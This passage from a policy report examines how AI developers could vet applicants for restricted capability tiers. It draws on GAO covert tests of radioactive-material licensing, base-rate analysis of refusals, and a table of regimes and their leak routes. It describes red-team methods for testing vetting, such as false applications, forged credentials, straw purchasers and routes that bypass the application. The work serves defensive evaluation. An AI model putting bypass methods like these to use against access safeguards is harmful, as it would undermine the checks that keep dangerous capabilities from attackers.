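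The licensing offices' statistics would not have revealed the problem, because these companies never applied for a license. Better vetting at one point in the process had left the seller's weaker check as the easier one to pass.

The NRC reminded sellers of the existing rules and drafted a new one that would have required them to confirm category 3 licenses with the regulator or in an online system. The commissioners split two to two in March 2024, so the rule failed. In March 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open. The NRC had also delayed its work on harder-to-forge licenses and expected to finish that work in early 2027.

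The NRC and GAO disagree partly about what to count as harm. The NRC considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which a dirty bomb made with a category 3 quantity of radioactive material probably wouldn't cause. GAO also counts deaths during evacuations and the cost of cleaning up. A 2019 accident at the University of Washington released less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. GAO has the better case, because the main purpose of a dirty bomb would be to cause panic and disruption.

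The NRC looks much better in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), which reports that it carried out 100 percent of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. The recommendations on forged licenses date from 2016 and 2022, so the 100 percent figure doesn't include them.

### What a covert test can measure

These tests were good at finding gaps but too small to measure a detection rate. If the three regulators in 2015 had been a random sample, one success in three attempts would be consistent with a true success rate from about 1 to 91 percent. A determined criminal would also have furnished the office, and so might have succeeded more often. The shell company experiment sent thousands of emails, enough to estimate a rate.

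An AI developer could manage something in between. If an outside team filed 100 false applications for a restricted tier and the reviewers stopped them all, the developer could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of similar applications get through. The team should try several methods, because a test with forged certificates wouldn't measure how well reviewers catch straw purchasers. It should also try routes that bypass the application, as GAO did in its third test.

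The team could mix in 100 honest applications from people with unusual backgrounds, such as self-taught testers or staff of very new firms. Otherwise a reviewer who refused everybody would get a perfect score. Some of the tests would need a government partner, because a private tester can't lawfully forge a passport. As GAO did with the packages, the team should give up any access it gains before using it.

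### Where strict vetting belongs

When attackers are rare, most refusals can be wrong, as with matches to banned users. The next table applies the same hypothetical check to a broad service and a narrow tier. The check catches 90 percent of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Broad service | Narrow tier |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious applicants | 100 | 10 |
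| Malicious applicants stopped | 90 | 9 |
| Honest applicants refused | 9,999 | About 50 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 0.9% | 15% |

The false denial rate is 1 percent in both columns, but more than 99 percent of the broad service's refusals are mistakes. Both figures are accurate, so a developer could advertise the first while a critic quoted the second.

A larger share of refusals are correct in the narrow tier because 1 in 500 of its applicants is malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the broad service. The tier's small size doesn't raise that share. If only one of its 5,000 applicants were malicious, fewer than 2 percent of refusals would be correct. Attackers are probably more common among applicants for dangerous capabilities, which they seek, but nobody knows by how much.

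Size matters for a different reason. Staff can investigate 59 refusals individually, but in the broad service they would face 10,089. If reviewers examined them all, confirmed 90 percent of the malicious applicants and cleared 95 percent of the honest ones, the service would refuse 81 attackers and about 500 honest people, so about 14 percent of refusals would be correct. But the reviewers would wrongly clear nine attackers and, at half an hour per case, spend about 5,000 hours on the work.

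A developer should therefore reserve strict vetting for narrow tiers with capabilities that could do great harm, and let most people use the rest without it. Strict vetting still lets through one attacker in ten. If a single success could be catastrophic, the developer also needs monitoring and may need to withhold the capability.

### Four places a regime can fail

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, compares seven American regimes that make companies protect sensitive data or dangerous sites, including rules for nuclear plants, medical records and payment cards. These regimes mostly govern companies' own security, but the four elements that Mitch and colleagues consider critical also apply to vetting.

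The body in charge needs **institutional capacity**, meaning legal authority, expertise and enough staff. From 2010 to 2023, the office that enforces medical privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators, and at one point had 60, while complaints and reported incidents rose substantially. Slow approval can also lead honest users to turn to alternatives, as when the government's program for approving cloud services fell behind and some agencies used unapproved services instead.

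Detailed rules are easier to check, but they can encourage companies to complete a checklist without thinking about security. Flexible rules fit more situations, but an expert has to judge whether a company's plan is good enough, and small firms may struggle to write such a plan.

Verification shows whether people follow the requirements. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Automated checks can also fail. Some payment companies got security certificates because the scanning tools missed known flaws.

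Enforcement includes fines, loss of a license and bad publicity. Most of the regimes, like the select agent program, use penalties sparingly and give companies time to fix problems first.

GAO's results fit this scheme fairly well. In 2007 the requirements were too weak because a visit was optional. In 2015 the requirement existed but a reviewer didn't follow it. In the last test, vendors had no duty to verify category 3 licenses with the regulator.

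Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regime produces the best security because companies and regulators publish too little data. AI developers could avoid that problem by collecting comparable figures while their programs are still new.

### The precedents side by side

| Regime | Main enforcement | Main leak | Main burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | Declarations and inspections | Unlisted chemicals, such as Novichok agents before 2020 | Declarations above set amounts, such as 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 |
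| Drug precursors | Registration, quotas and purchase limits | New precursors and suppliers; prices recovered within four months of the 1995 shutdown | A limit of 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month |
| Licensed software (Cobalt Strike) | Keys, lawsuits and server takedowns | Cracked copies; police and partners targeted 690 instances in one week | Vetting before purchase |
| Bank accounts | Identity checks, monitoring and fines | Companies with hidden owners, available after about a dozen emails | Closed accounts; about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed some over laundering risk |
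| Select agents | Registration, FBI checks and inspections | Trusted insiders, and DNA by mail from 36 of 38 suppliers | Delay; two applications from 2019 were still open in 2024 |
| Prescription opioids | Registration, quotas and prescriptions | Friends and relatives, the latest source for 51% of people who misused painkillers | Lost treatment; 41% of Michigan clinics wouldn't prescribe to a patient already taking opioids |
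| Exports | Licenses, end-use checks and prosecution | Smuggling of perhaps 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024 | Continuing checks on customers, and 19 days without Fable 5 |
| Guns | Background checks and signed forms | Straw purchasers, in 39.5% of trafficking cases with a known route | A form and a check when buying from a dealer |
| Radioactive material | Licenses and site visits | Forged licenses, which two vendors accepted | A site visit for applicants the regulator doesn't know |

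Nobody can rank the regimes with these figures, because the percentages have different denominators, such as people, investigations and banks.

In most rows of the table, the person who ends up with the controlled item never goes through the main check. People can use a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike without being vetted by Fortra, or take a cousin's prescription pill without seeing the doctor. A developer that measures only its decisions on applications would miss these leaks.

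### What developers could publish

| Figure | What OpenAI and Anthropic publish now |
|---|---|
| Applications, approvals and refusals for each tier | Rough program sizes |
| Share of applications answered on time | Anthropic's targets, but apparently not its results |
| Share of refusals that a second review finds wrong | Anthropic's successful appeals against bans, for all accounts together |
| False applications that pass a covert test | Apparently nothing |
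| Confirmed misuse by route, such as approved, shared or stolen accounts | Individual cases |
| Attacks that succeed under each tier's safeguards | Anthropic's test of 50 attempts per tier |

The program sizes are too vague to use as denominators. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams", which could mean 2,000 people or 9,000. Without the number of applicants, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI refuses one person in ten or nine in ten.

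Developers have a reason to withhold such figures, because a developer that looked hard for misuse and reported it would seem more dangerous than a competitor that didn't look. A common reporting form would reduce this problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes some online services report the error rates of their automated moderation, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) points readers to the company's completed templates. Those templates weren't designed to cover applications for access to restricted models, but regulators could write one for that purpose.

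Developers would also need to describe their access tiers in the same terms. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a shared vocabulary for the levels of access that outside evaluators receive. A shared vocabulary would help with customers' access too, since "approved" may mean that a user showed a passport at one company and a professional record at another.

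Publishing the results of a covert test could help attackers. GAO's 2022 public report limited this risk by giving the number of purchases and leaving out details that someone could exploit. A developer could likewise publish how many false applications got through, such as 6 of 100, and withhold which forgeries worked.
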